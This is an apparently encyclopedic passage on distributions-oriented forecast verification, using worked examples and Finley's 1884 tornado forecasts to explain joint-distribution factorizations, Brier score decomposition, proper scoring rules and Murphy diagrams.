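# Distributions-oriented forecast verification: judging forecasts by the joint distribution of forecasts and observations

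## How the joint distribution describes forecast quality

Forecast verification compares past forecasts with what then happened. The data are pairs, each consisting of a forecast f and the observation o for the same place and time. The forecast may be a temperature, a yes or no, or a probability. Most verification methods began in weather forecasting, but they also work for river flows, solar flares and elections. National weather services were early users. The Canadian service, which dates from 1871, first used verification to justify its existence to Parliament (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989, *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology*).

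Most evaluators use measures-oriented verification, which reduces the list of pairs to one or two numbers, such as the mean squared error. Distributions-oriented verification starts from the joint distribution p(f, o), the relative frequency of every combination of forecast and observation in the list. The approach comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler. In *A general framework for forecast verification* (1987), they factored the joint distribution in two ways, named each factorization, and showed that existing verification methods already relied on summaries of its parts. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, thought it perhaps the most important paper Murphy had a hand in.

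Distributions-oriented verification was a reaction against traditional practice, which Murphy and Winkler (1992), in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, described as largely the computation of a few overall performance measures. Stanski and his colleagues, who worked for the Canadian weather service, had seen attempts to give management a single number for the quality of every forecast the service issued. Forecasters found such numbers frustrating because they could learn from a summary score that one numerical model beat another slightly on average, but not in which weather to prefer it. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, trace the worry about single scores to Glenn Brier, who in 1948, two years before he published the Brier score, warned against "the search for and insistence upon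 a single index".

Summary scores help managers track whether forecasts are improving, but Wilks and Godfrey (2002) object that a single score doesn't identify specific ways for forecast providers to improve or give users enough information to make the best decisions. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still lists as a known limitation that scores alone cannot identify specific deficiencies, such as systematic biases.

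### Two forecasters with the same score

Imagine 200 days with rain on 100 of them, and two forecasters who each state a probability of rain every day. Forecaster A only ever says 0.3 or 0.7, each on 100 days. Forecaster B is bolder and says 0.1 or 0.9, again on 100 days each. The counts come out like this:

| Forecast | Days with rain | Dry days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
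| A says 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| B says 0.1 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| B says 0.9 | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Dividing each of A's four counts by 200 gives A's joint distribution: 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15. B's is 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125.

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. When A forecasts 0.3, the squared error is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Rain follows on 30% of those days, so the average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. By symmetry, the days with a forecast of 0.7 have the same average, so A's overall score is 0.21. The same calculation for B gives 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01, which is also 0.21.

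The two forecasters tie, but their records differ in a way that matters to people who use the forecasts. It rains on 30% of the days when A forecasts a 0.3 probability of rain, but on 25% of the days when B forecasts 0.1.

### Splitting the joint distribution

The first of Murphy and Winkler's two factorizations amounts to reading the table by rows:

p(f, o) = p(o|f) p(f)

Here p(f), called refinement, is how often the forecaster issues each forecast, and p(o|f), called calibration, is how often each outcome follows a given forecast. These terms give the calibration-refinement factorization its name. For B, p(f) is one half for each of the two forecasts, and p(rain|0.9) is 0.75.

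The second factorization reads the table by columns:

p(f, o) = p(f|o) p(o)

Here p(o) is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and p(f|o) describes how often the forecaster gave each forecast before each outcome. For example, B forecast 0.9 before three-quarters of rainy days. Murphy and Winkler called p(f|o) the likelihood, so p(f|o)p(o) is the likelihood-base rate factorization.

Each version contains all the information in the joint distribution, and Bayes' theorem converts one into the other: p(o|f) = p(f|o) p(o) / p(f). The conversion depends on the base rate, p(o). Suppose A moves to a desert station where it rains one day in ten, and keeps the same ability to tell wet days from dry, so that a forecast of 0.7 still comes before 70% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. In 1,000 days there are 100 wet days, which produce 70 forecasts of 0.7, and 900 dry days, which produce 270.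 Rain now follows 70 of 340 such forecasts, or about 21%. A's likelihoods have not changed, but the forecasts are now badly calibrated. A sensible forecaster would lower the numbers after the move, but the example shows why an evaluator should be wary of comparing forecast quality between places with different climates. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, gives that warning for several common measures, including the false alarm ratio, the share of "yes" forecasts that turn out wrong.

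In *A note on the use of the word 'likelihood'*, Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann recommend that meteorologists drop Murphy and Winkler's 1987 use of "likelihood" for p(f|o). They point out that in statistics a likelihood is the probability of the modelled quantity, given the predictors, as a function of the model's parameters. Someone who fits a regression to predict temperature from a forecast therefore maximizes a likelihood of the form p(o|f), which Murphy and Winkler called calibration. The 1987 usage has some justification, because if one treats the weather as the unknown and the forecast as the evidence, p(f|o) is what Bayesians call the likelihood. The choice of word doesn't affect the algebra, but it can confuse readers who move between the statistical and meteorological literatures, particularly when people fit models to forecast-observation pairs.

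### The attributes of quality

Splitting the joint distribution lets an evaluator name different aspects of forecast quality, usually called attributes. Their definitions vary a little between authors, and those used here largely follow Brown and the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Forecast Verification Glossary*.

Bias is the difference between the mean forecast and the mean observation. It depends only on p(f) and p(o), not on which forecast went with which outcome, so it is the weakest of these tests. A and B both have zero bias because each forecasts 0.5 on average and it rains half the time. B's low forecasts are too low and its high forecasts too high by the same amount, so the errors cancel.

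Reliability, the agreement between each forecast and the average observation that follows it, can reveal errors that bias does not. It is computed from p(o|f). Evaluators usually plot the average observation against the forecast in a reliability diagram, and the plotted curve is called the calibration function. A's two points lie exactly on the diagonal, where the average observation equals the forecast. B's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are followed by average observations of 0.25 and 0.75, a typical pattern for an overconfident forecaster.

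Resolution is how much the average observation differs from one forecast value to another. It also comes from p(o|f), together with the base rate, but it does not depend on whether the forecast values are right. Stanski and colleagues give an extreme example in which rain follows 70% of the time after forecasts of 30%, and 20% of the time after forecasts of 90%. These probabilities are badly wrong, but the forecasts still separate wetter days from drier ones, so they have resolution, and someone who knew the record could make good use of them.

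Discrimination is how much the forecasts issued before different outcomes differ. It conditions on the outcome rather than the forecast, so it belongs to the likelihood-base rate factorization. Brown measures it as the mean forecast before events minus the mean forecast before non-events. This gap is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 for A and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for B. Part of B's advantage comes only from using more extreme numbers. If B had issued 0.25 and 0.75 on the same days, its gap would be 0.25, still wider than A's.

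Forecasts with no resolution also have no discrimination, and vice versa. If rain is equally frequent after every forecast, then forecasts and outcomes are independent, so the distribution of forecasts is the same before wet days as before dry ones. Neither property guarantees reliability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) repeats an observation from the 1987 paper that forecasts can discriminate perfectly and still be uncalibrated. For example, someone who says 0.4 before every wet day and 0.3 before every dry day perfectly distinguishes the two, but their Brier score over the 200 days would be 0.225, worse than A's or B's.

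Sharpness is how far and how often forecasts depart from the base rate, and is a property of p(f) alone. A common measure is the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.04 for A and 0.16 for B. Stanski and colleagues describe sharpness as the tendency to "go out on a limb". Sharpness alone does not make forecasts good, because a forecaster with no skill can be perfectly sharp by always giving 0 or 1 as the probability of heads in a coin toss.

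Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast. With the Brier score, the skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference's. A reference forecast of 0.5 every day would score 0.25 on the 200 days, so A and B both have a skill score of 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. Skill depends on the whole joint distribution, because accuracy depends on how forecasts and outcomes are paired, so it is not specific to either factorization.

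| Attribute | Where it comes from | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (mean forecast minus base rate) | Frequencies of forecasts and of outcomes, separately | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability (mean squared gap, lower is better) | Outcomes given forecasts | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | Outcomes given forecasts, and the base rate | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Discrimination (gap in mean forecast) | Forecasts given outcomes | 0.16 | 0.40 |
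| Sharpness (variance of forecasts) | Frequencies of forecasts | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | Whole joint distribution | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Skill score against the base rate | Whole joint distribution | 0.16 | 0.16 |

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the same division to quantile forecasts, which state a value that the outcome should stay below with a given probability. Reliability and resolution again come from the first factorization, and discrimination from the second.

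Brown gives a real example similar to the invented one. Two experienced forecasters gave probabilities of aircraft icing near several large US cities, using 13 allowed values. They issued outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead and short-term forecasts for 1 to 8 hours ahead. The outlooks had almost no bias and were close to reliable. The short-term forecasts were too high by 0.11 on average, and when they gave a probability of 0.5, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time. But the short-term forecasts were sharper and discriminated better: their mean probability was 0.66 before icing and 0.37 otherwise, against 0.59 and 0.45 for the outlooks. Their Brier score was also better, 0.17 against 0.21. Comparing these raw scores is not quite fair, because icing occurred in 35% of the short-term cases and 52% of the outlook cases, and events that occur about half the time are harder to forecast.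 The skill scores, which allow for that, were 0.24 for the short-term forecasts and 0.17 for the outlooks. From the bias and reliability results, an office issuing both types of forecast could learn to lower its short-term probabilities, which it could not learn from the Brier scores alone.

### Taking the Brier score apart

The numbers for reliability and resolution in the table come from a formula that Murphy published in 1973. The derivation needs only school algebra. Fix one forecast value f, and write c(f) for the calibration function, here the frequency of rain after that forecast. On a share c(f) of those days it rains and the squared error is (1 − f)². On the rest the squared error is f². The average for that forecast value is

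c(f) (1 − f)² + [1 − c(f)] f² = [f − c(f)]² + c(f) [1 − c(f)]

as one can check by multiplying out: both sides equal f² − 2f c(f) + c(f). The first piece on the right is the penalty for a wrong label. The second is the variance of the outcomes among days that share the same forecast, and no relabelling can remove it.

Now average over all the forecast values, weighting each by how often the forecaster used it, p(f). Write b for the base rate. The variance of all the outcomes together is b(1 − b), and it splits into the variance within the groups of days that share a forecast and the variance between the groups. So the within-group part equals b(1 − b) minus the between-group part, which is Σ p(f) [c(f) − b]². Putting this together,

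Brier score = Σ p(f) [f − c(f)]² − Σ p(f) [c(f) − b]² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name of the first often causes confusion, because the term measures how unreliable the forecasts are, so a small value means good reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is largest when the event happens half the time. The sum is 0 − 0.04 + 0.25 for A and 0.0225 − 0.0625 + 0.25 for B, and both equal 0.21. B has higher resolution than A, but its worse reliability cancels that advantage.

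Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the terms through recalibration, which means correcting forecasts using the relationship between past forecasts and observations. The simplest way is to replace each forecast with the frequency at which the event followed it. For B, that changes 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.9 to 0.75. Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the resulting improvement in the Brier score. B's score falls from 0.21 to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, a difference of 0.0225, as in the table. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, here 0.25, and resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score, 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625.

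This reading extends to other scores, because one can always take the differences between the scores of the issued, recalibrated and reference forecasts. Siegert cites a proof by Bröcker that every proper scoring rule, meaning a score that forecasters optimize on average by reporting the probability they believe, splits into the same three non-negative parts. This reading also makes explicit two choices that are implicit in the original formula.

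A forecast's measured skill depends partly on the reference it is compared with. Siegert removed a constant warm bias from forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, then scored them with a generalization of the Brier score to continuous quantities. The forecasts beat the long-run distribution of temperatures by more than a third, but they beat a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, which picks up the warming trend, by less than a quarter. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2005), in their reply to Glahn, prefer not to use forecasts that have some skill as the reference, but the question remains unsettled.

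The other choice is the method of recalibration. Replacing each forecast by its observed frequency works when every forecast value was issued on many days. But with 200 different forecast values on 200 days, each frequency is a single 0 or 1, so the recalibrated forecasts match the outcomes perfectly and the formula gives the maximum resolution. Grouping similar forecasts into bins avoids this, but the three terms may then not add up to the score of the forecasts as issued.

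### Whether B is better than A

B would beat A after recalibration, but there is disagreement about how much that should count. Jolliffe and Stephenson argue that poor resolution is hard to fix, whereas a correction based on past forecasts and observations can in principle remove poor reliability. On that view, B is the more promising forecaster. Glahn objects that verification should judge the forecasts that people received. A user who privately corrects a biased forecast is playing "a dangerous game", because the provider may also notice the bias and remove it, and then the user's correction makes the forecast worse.

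Jolliffe and Stephenson concede much of this. Most users take forecasts at face value and would never think of recalibrating them, and those who might consider it often lack the past record they need. Recalibration also assumes that the relationship between forecast and outcome will stay the same. Perhaps developers should care most about resolution and the public about reliability, though the public also benefits from resolution once someone has recalibrated the forecasts before they reach it.

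A and B have the same Brier score, but which is better for a user depends on the user's losses, as a small decision problem of a type that Brown describes shows. A user can pay 1 each day for protection against rain, and otherwise loses 5 if it rains. Protection is worth buying whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2. With A's forecasts, this user buys protection every day and spends 1 a day. With B's, taken at face value, the user goes unprotected on the days marked 0.1, loses an average of 1.25 on those days, and spends 1.125 a day overall, so A is better. If the loss is 2 instead of 5, protection is worth buying only when the chance of rain is above 0.5. A's forecasts then cost the user 0.8 a day and B's cost 0.75, so B is better.

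Recalibrating B's forecasts removes the disagreement. If we then swap 0.25 and 0.75 on a random tenth of the days, rain follows the lower forecast 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of the time and, by symmetry, the higher one 70% of the time, which exactly matches A's record. A's forecasts are therefore statistically equivalent to B's with noise added, and no user, whatever their costs, can do better with the noisy version. Statisticians call this relation sufficiency. Brown notes that it is the condition under which all users would prefer one set of forecasts to another, and that such clear rankings become difficult to establish when forecasts take more than two values.

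### From the distribution to a score, and not back

The mean of any quantity S(f, o) over the list of pairs can be rewritten by collecting identical pairs:

average of S = Σ S(f, o) p(f, o)

with the sum over all combinations. For the Brier score S is (f − o)², and for bias it is f − o. The expected costs of the two users above have the same form, with S as the daily expense. Measures that are not simple averages, such as the correlation between forecasts and observations, work just as well. If shuffling the pairs leaves a measure unchanged, the measure can depend only on how many times each combination occurs, which means on p(f, o) and perhaps on N, the number of pairs. So a person who holds the joint distribution can compute every score of this kind, including those that nobody has invented yet.

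A and B have different records but the same Brier score, 0.21, and infinitely many other records would also produce it. Readers who are given only the score therefore cannot recover the joint distribution.

The joint distribution also leaves out some information, including the order in which the days occurred. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center says it contains all the information relevant to verification except time relationships, and Brooks and Doswell make the same reservation. The 30 wet days on which A had said 0.3 might be scattered over the 200, or they might form a single wet month that A failed to anticipate. The table of counts would be the same either way. A forecast office would want to know which happened, and so would a statistician, because a run of similar days provides less independent evidence than the same number of separate days.

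The joint distribution also omits everything the forecaster or the evaluator knew besides f. Suppose A forecast 0.3 on 50 summer days, with rain on 5 of them, and on 50 winter days, with rain on 25. It rained on 30% of these days, so A looks perfectly reliable, but anyone who took the season into account could do better. In current terminology A is auto-calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that a user who knows only an auto-calibrated forecast should use it as it stands. Auto-calibration does not guarantee that the forecaster used all the available information. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* defends testing only for auto-calibration on practical grounds, since an evaluator can always condition on the forecast but often has no access to what the forecaster knew.

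Evaluators can recover such information by splitting the sample. Stanski and colleagues compared yes-or-no rain forecasts for four Canadian stations by season, in effect adding season as a third variable. They note that in Canada such forecasts are usually more accurate in winter, because small summer showers are hard to predict. But splitting the sample cannot show whether a forecast matched what the forecaster believed, which outsiders can rarely check. Brooks and Doswell, following Murphy, call this match consistency and distinguish it from quality, the match between forecasts and observations.

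### Counting the free numbers

The drawback of working with the whole joint distribution is the number of free quantities needed to specify it, which Murphy calls its dimensionality. With I possible forecast values and J possible observations, there are IJ combinations. Their relative frequencies add up to one, so the last follows from the others, and the dimensionality is IJ − 1.

For A or B, the joint distribution has 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 free numbers. Brown works out the common case of 13 permitted probabilities for an event that either happens or does not, which gives 13 × 2 − 1 = 25. Both factorizations give the same total. Factoring by rows gives 13 event frequencies, one for each forecast value, plus 12 free numbers for how often the forecaster used each value. Factoring by columns gives 12 free numbers for the forecasts before events, 12 for the forecasts before non-events, and one base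 rate. A verification report that gives only a Brier score and a bias contains two numbers, compared with these 25.

Comparing two forecasting systems on the same occasions involves a higher dimensionality than verifying one. If one system has I possible forecasts, the other has J, and there are K possible observations, the dimensionality is IJK − 1. Brooks and Doswell give the example of cloud cover in tenths, from 0 to 1. The two systems and the observations each have 11 possible values, so the dimensionality is 11 × 11 × 11 − 1 = 1,330.

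Separate tables for each system omit how the systems' forecasts relate to each other. For A and B, two separate tables have five free numbers (three each, with the shared base rate counted once), while the three-way distribution has 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7. The other two describe how often A and B agree on wet days and on dry days. Without them, nobody can tell whether the two forecasters miss the same wet days, or whether a user would gain by using both. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* describes the "prediction space", which Gneiting and Ranjan defined in 2013, as a joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes that formalizes ideas going back to Murphy and Winkler. In a prediction space, each forecast can be a whole probability distribution instead of a single number.

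A few hundred forecasts are too few to estimate the frequencies in a joint distribution table with 1,330 cells, a problem Brooks and Doswell had with temperatures in Oklahoma City. One solution is a parametric joint model, which replaces the table with a formula that has a few adjustable constants.

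## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 and the choice of a score

The smallest possible joint distribution describes a yes-or-no forecast of an event that either happens or does not. Its best-known example is a set of tornado forecasts from 1884. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which issued the government's weather forecasts, studied the weather maps twice a day from March to May and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled Finley's published monthly results into one table, counting "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado:

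| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged his forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which for the whole table is (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been correct 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

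Finley had just over 800 reporting stations for all 18 districts, and he admitted that their reports were incomplete. He forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as people reported, and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, thinks the sparse network is the most likely reason. Some of the 72 false alarms were therefore probably correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, which affects every score computed from the table.

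### The scores proposed in reply

Gilbert first proposed leaving out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, which were easy to make. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or observed, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. But he saw that this ratio also depends on how common the event is. The same formula applied to Finley's forecasts of no tornado gives 0.966.

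Gilbert therefore corrected for luck. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. He subtracted this from both the top and the bottom of the fraction 28/123, which gives 26.2/121.2 = 0.216. The corrected score is the same whether one scores the tornado forecasts or the forecasts of no tornado.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share i of the predictions and a guesser had made the rest. If the guesser forecasts a tornado with probability k regardless of the weather, the two together forecast a tornado in a share i + (1 − i)k of the cases with a tornado and a share (1 − i)k of the cases without one. Subtracting the second share from the first gives i for any value of k. For Finley, i is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His record looks like the combined record of an infallible forecaster who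 made 52% of the predictions and a guesser who made the rest, forecasting a tornado about once in 18 tries.

M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, multiplied Peirce's difference by the corresponding difference in the other direction, the frequency of tornadoes after a tornado forecast minus their frequency after a forecast of none. This gives 0.523 × (0.280 − 0.009) = 0.142. H. H. Clayton later proposed the second factor, 0.271, as a score by itself. In 1888 Doolittle also corrected Finley's own percentage for chance. Random forecasts with the same totals would be right 94.7% of the time, and Finley's forecasts achieved 0.355 of the possible improvement over that rate. Doolittle thought that averages of the success rates for two such different kinds of prediction were worthless, and that removing the chance part "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Meteorologists nevertheless use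 the corrected score widely, calling it the Heidke skill score after an author who proposed it again in 1926. Gilbert's and Peirce's scores also reappeared under new names, among them the threat score, the critical success index and the true skill statistic.

The table below gives these scores for Finley, for someone who never forecasts a tornado, and for an invented forecaster more cautious than Finley. The cautious forecaster issues only 20 tornado forecasts, of which 14 are correct and 6 are false alarms, and misses 37 tornadoes.

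| Score | Finley | Never forecasting | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gilbert, ratio of verification | 0.228 | 0 | 0.246 |
| Gilbert, corrected for chance | 0.216 | 0 | 0.241 |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0 | 0.272 |
| Doolittle, 1885 | 0.142 | undefined | 0.187 |
| Doolittle, 1888 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.388 |
| Clayton | 0.271 | undefined | 0.687 |

Finley's forecasts do worse than never forecasting a tornado on percentage correct, but better on the four other scores that have a value for both. Those four results vindicate him less than they seem to, because all four scores give zero to a person who never forecasts a tornado, and three of them do so because their inventors wanted to give no credit for correct forecasts due to chance.

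The new scores also disagree on whether Finley beats the cautious forecaster. He is well ahead on Peirce's score and behind on all the others. In Peirce's formula an extra hit adds 1/51 and an extra false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit makes up for 54 false alarms. In the percentage correct, one hit makes up for one false alarm. Each formula sets how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, but of the three early critics only Peirce also wrote down a formula for the profit from a prediction.

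The hit rate, the share of tornadoes that somebody forecast, would be the worst score to use alone, because a person who forecasts a tornado everywhere every day has a perfect hit rate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* demonstrates the same effect with simulated forecasts of a continuous quantity. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and another added a large constant error to the same forecasts. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the second. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the first and 1.16 for the second, so the deliberately bad forecasts scored better.

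The evidence that Finley had skill is still strong. Stephenson's preferred measure is the odds ratio, (28 × 2,680)/(72 × 23) = 45.3, which would be 1 if forecasts and tornadoes were unrelated. Its logarithm is 3.81 with a standard error of 0.31, about twelve standard errors from zero. This standard error assumes that the 2,803 cases are independent. A single storm system can cross several districts, so the real uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

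### Three numbers fix the table

Given the total, three more numbers are enough to determine Finley's table. Stephenson shows that these can be the frequency bias (tornadoes forecast divided by tornadoes observed, 1.96), the hit rate (0.549) and the false alarm rate (0.026, the share of cases without a tornado in which Finley forecast one).

To rebuild the table, write B, H and F for these numbers, N for the total and E for the unknown number of tornadoes. There are HE hits and BE forecasts of a tornado, so there are (B − H)E false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by F gives the number of non-tornadoes. Tornadoes and non-tornadoes together make N, and solving for E gives

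E = N F / (B − H + F)

The rounded values give 2,803 × 0.026/1.437 = 50.7 observed tornadoes, which must be 51 because the count is a whole number. There were then 0.549 × 51 = 28 hits and 1.96 × 51 = 100 tornado forecasts, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction.

An office that publishes three such scores, all independent of one another, has therefore published the whole joint distribution, and it could equally well print the counts. Peirce's score, Clayton's score and Doolittle's 1885 score give only two independent numbers, because Doolittle's is the product of the other two. Peirce started from the principle that two methods with the same four frequencies in the long run are equally successful, which Murphy reads as an early form of the joint-distribution view.

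### Which users gain

As with protection against rain in the previous section, someone who can pay a cost C to prevent a loss L from a tornado should do so when the probability of a tornado exceeds the cost-loss ratio r = C/L.

Only the distribution of outcomes after each forecast matters for this decision. A tornado followed 28 of Finley's 100 warnings, or 28%, and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of none, or 0.85%. A user with r above 0.28 should not pay for protection even after a warning. A user with r below 0.0085 should always pay, even after a forecast of no tornado. The forecasts change the decisions only of people between these two values, and those people all gain. The total expense over the 2,803 occasions, in units of L, shows by how much:

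| Cost-loss ratio r | Always protect | Never protect | Protect after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14.0 | 51 | 23.5 |
| 0.02 | 56.1 | 51 | 25.0 |
| 0.10 | 280.3 | 51 | 33.0 |
| 0.25 | 700.8 | 51 | 48.0 |
| 0.50 | 1,401.5 | 51 | 73.0 |

The last row shows why Finley's forecasts did worse on percentage correct than never forecasting a tornado. Percentage correct counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, which they are for someone whose protection costs half the loss. That person is better off ignoring Finley, but probably few people facing a tornado are in that position.

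Peirce's score also corresponds to a particular user, whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate, 51/2,803 = 0.018. Always protecting and never protecting both cost this user 51 times the loss from one unprotected tornado. Finley's warnings reduce the expense to 24.8 and perfect forecasts would reduce it to 0.9, so this user gets (51 − 24.8)/(51 − 0.9) = 0.523 of the possible saving, which equals Peirce's score and is a larger share than any other user gets.

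The range from 0.0085 to 0.28 refers to a tornado somewhere in a district, and the chance that the tornado strikes a given farm is far smaller. A railway or a relief service could perhaps act on Finley's warnings directly, while a farmer would need a much lower ratio. The range also averages over forecasts of unequal quality. Tornadoes followed only 6 of 43 warnings in March but 8 of 10 of the eight-hour warnings in May. Ten warnings are too few to prove that Finley had improved, but a user who relied on 28% in both months would have overestimated the chance of a tornado after a warning in March and underestimated it in May.

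The idea that a forecast's value depends on the stakes is about as old as Finley's table. In 1890 Nichols, another participant in the debate, argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction. He also insisted on comparing how a user fares with the forecasts to how the same user would fare relying on common knowledge of the weather. The simplest version of this comparison is between using the forecasts and always or never protecting.

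### Proper scores as averages over users

Finley gave no probabilities. When a forecaster does, each user can compare the probability f with his or her own r. Measure a user's regret as the expense beyond what somebody who knew the outcome would have paid, in units of L:

- If f is above r and no tornado comes, the user has wasted r.
- If f is not above r and a tornado comes, the user has lost 1 where r would have been enough, a regret of 1 − r.
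- In the other cases the regret is zero.

For a fixed r, the average regret is a proper scoring rule, because a user who acts on the forecaster's honest belief has the lowest expected regret. A sum of many users' regrets, with any positive weights, is therefore also proper. Conversely, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of regrets over users with different cost-loss ratios.

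The reason is easiest to see for smooth rules under which a certain and correct forecast scores zero. Let S(f, 1) be the penalty if the event happens and S(f, 0) the penalty if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and announces f expects a penalty of

q S(f, 1) + (1 − q) S(f, 0)

For each f this is a straight line in q. Let G(q) be the height of the lowest line at q. Propriety means that the lowest line at q is the one for f = q, so the line for f touches the curve G at the point f. A curve made of the lowest parts of straight lines can only bend downwards, and a tangent is fixed by the height and slope of the curve where it touches. Reading off the two ends of the tangent gives

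S(f, 0) = G(f) − f G′(f) and S(f, 1) = G(f) + (1 − f) G′(f)

The amount of bending is w = −G″, which is never negative. Differentiating shows that as the forecast rises past r, the penalty for a non-event increases at the rate r w(r) and the penalty for an event decreases at the rate (1 − r) w(r). A user with cost-loss ratio r starts buying protection at that point, which raises their regret by r if the event doesn't happen and lowers it by 1 − r if it does. The whole penalty is therefore the sum of all users' regrets, with weight w(r) on users whose ratio is r.

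For the Brier score, G(q) = q(1 − q) and w(r) = 2, so every cost-loss ratio r from 0 to 1 has equal weight. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It has w(r) = 1/[r(1 − r)], so a user with r = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with r = 0.5. The percentage correct puts all its weight on r = 0.5, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*.

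Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that his method of comparison covers every proper scoring rule and every simple two-decision problem. Levinstein uses the theorem in philosophy, where it implies that a person who rates beliefs by the decisions they would lead to is already using a proper scoring rule.

Choosing a score thus means choosing a population of users, even if unintentionally, and that population can be an odd one. Relabeling Finley's two forecasts as probabilities of 0.28 and 0.0085 gives a Brier skill score of 0.142 against the base rate. This equals Doolittle's 1885 score, because both are the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. But the Brier score gives 72% of its weight to users with cost-loss ratios above 0.28, for whom these forecasts are useless. An office that cared about tornado shelters would want far more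 weight near zero.

### The Murphy diagram

One can plot the average regret for every r instead of choosing weights. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) call this plot a Murphy diagram, after similar diagrams that Murphy discussed in 1977, and extend it from probabilities to forecasts of means and quantiles. Lower curves are better, and the area under the curve is half the Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is never above another's does at least as well on every proper score and for every cost-loss user.

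The regret curves cross for forecasters A and B from the previous section, who gave rain probabilities of 0.3 or 0.7 and of 0.1 or 0.9. For r between 0.3 and 0.7, A's average regret is 0.15 and B's is 0.125. For r = 0.2, A's is 0.1 and B's is still 0.125. A is better for ratios between 0.1 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 0.9, B is better from 0.25 to 0.75, and they tie below 0.1 and above 0.9. The area under each curve is 0.105, half of their shared Brier score of 0.21. These areas weight all users equally, and almost any other weighting would break the tie.

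Crossings seem to be common. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for artificial data resembling a public survey on world affairs, in which ten forecasters each gave probabilities for 21 events. Only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters could be ordered for all users, though with so few events some of the crossings may be chance. In forecasts of solar flares a day ahead, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a Korean agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but lost on the logarithmic score, where its penalty was infinite. The logarithmic penalty is infinite when a forecaster calls something impossible and it happens. The forecasts of the US agency NOAA were better than the Korean ones for every user.

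A regret curve that is lower everywhere in the sample may not be reliably lower. Over 186 quarters of US data, professional forecasters' probabilities of a recession in the current quarter had lower regret at every r than those from a model based on interest rates, but the 95% confidence bands ruled out equal regret only for small r. The comparison also favored the professionals, who had news from within the quarter that the model lacked.

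### Sufficiency, and why it is rare

A Murphy diagram takes the forecasts at face value. Someone who knows a forecaster's record can correct the probabilities before using them, and for that person the question is which forecaster supplies more information. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, answer it with sufficiency, the relation that the recalibrated forecaster B had to A, which they took from the statistical theory of comparing experiments. For system X to be sufficient for system Y, there must be probabilities h(y|x) of replacing forecast x by forecast y such that, for each outcome o,

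p(y|o) = Σ h(y|x) p(x|o)

where the sum runs over all the forecasts x that X can issue. A user who has X's forecasts could make these random replacements and then do whatever a user of Y would do, so nobody is better off with Y alone.

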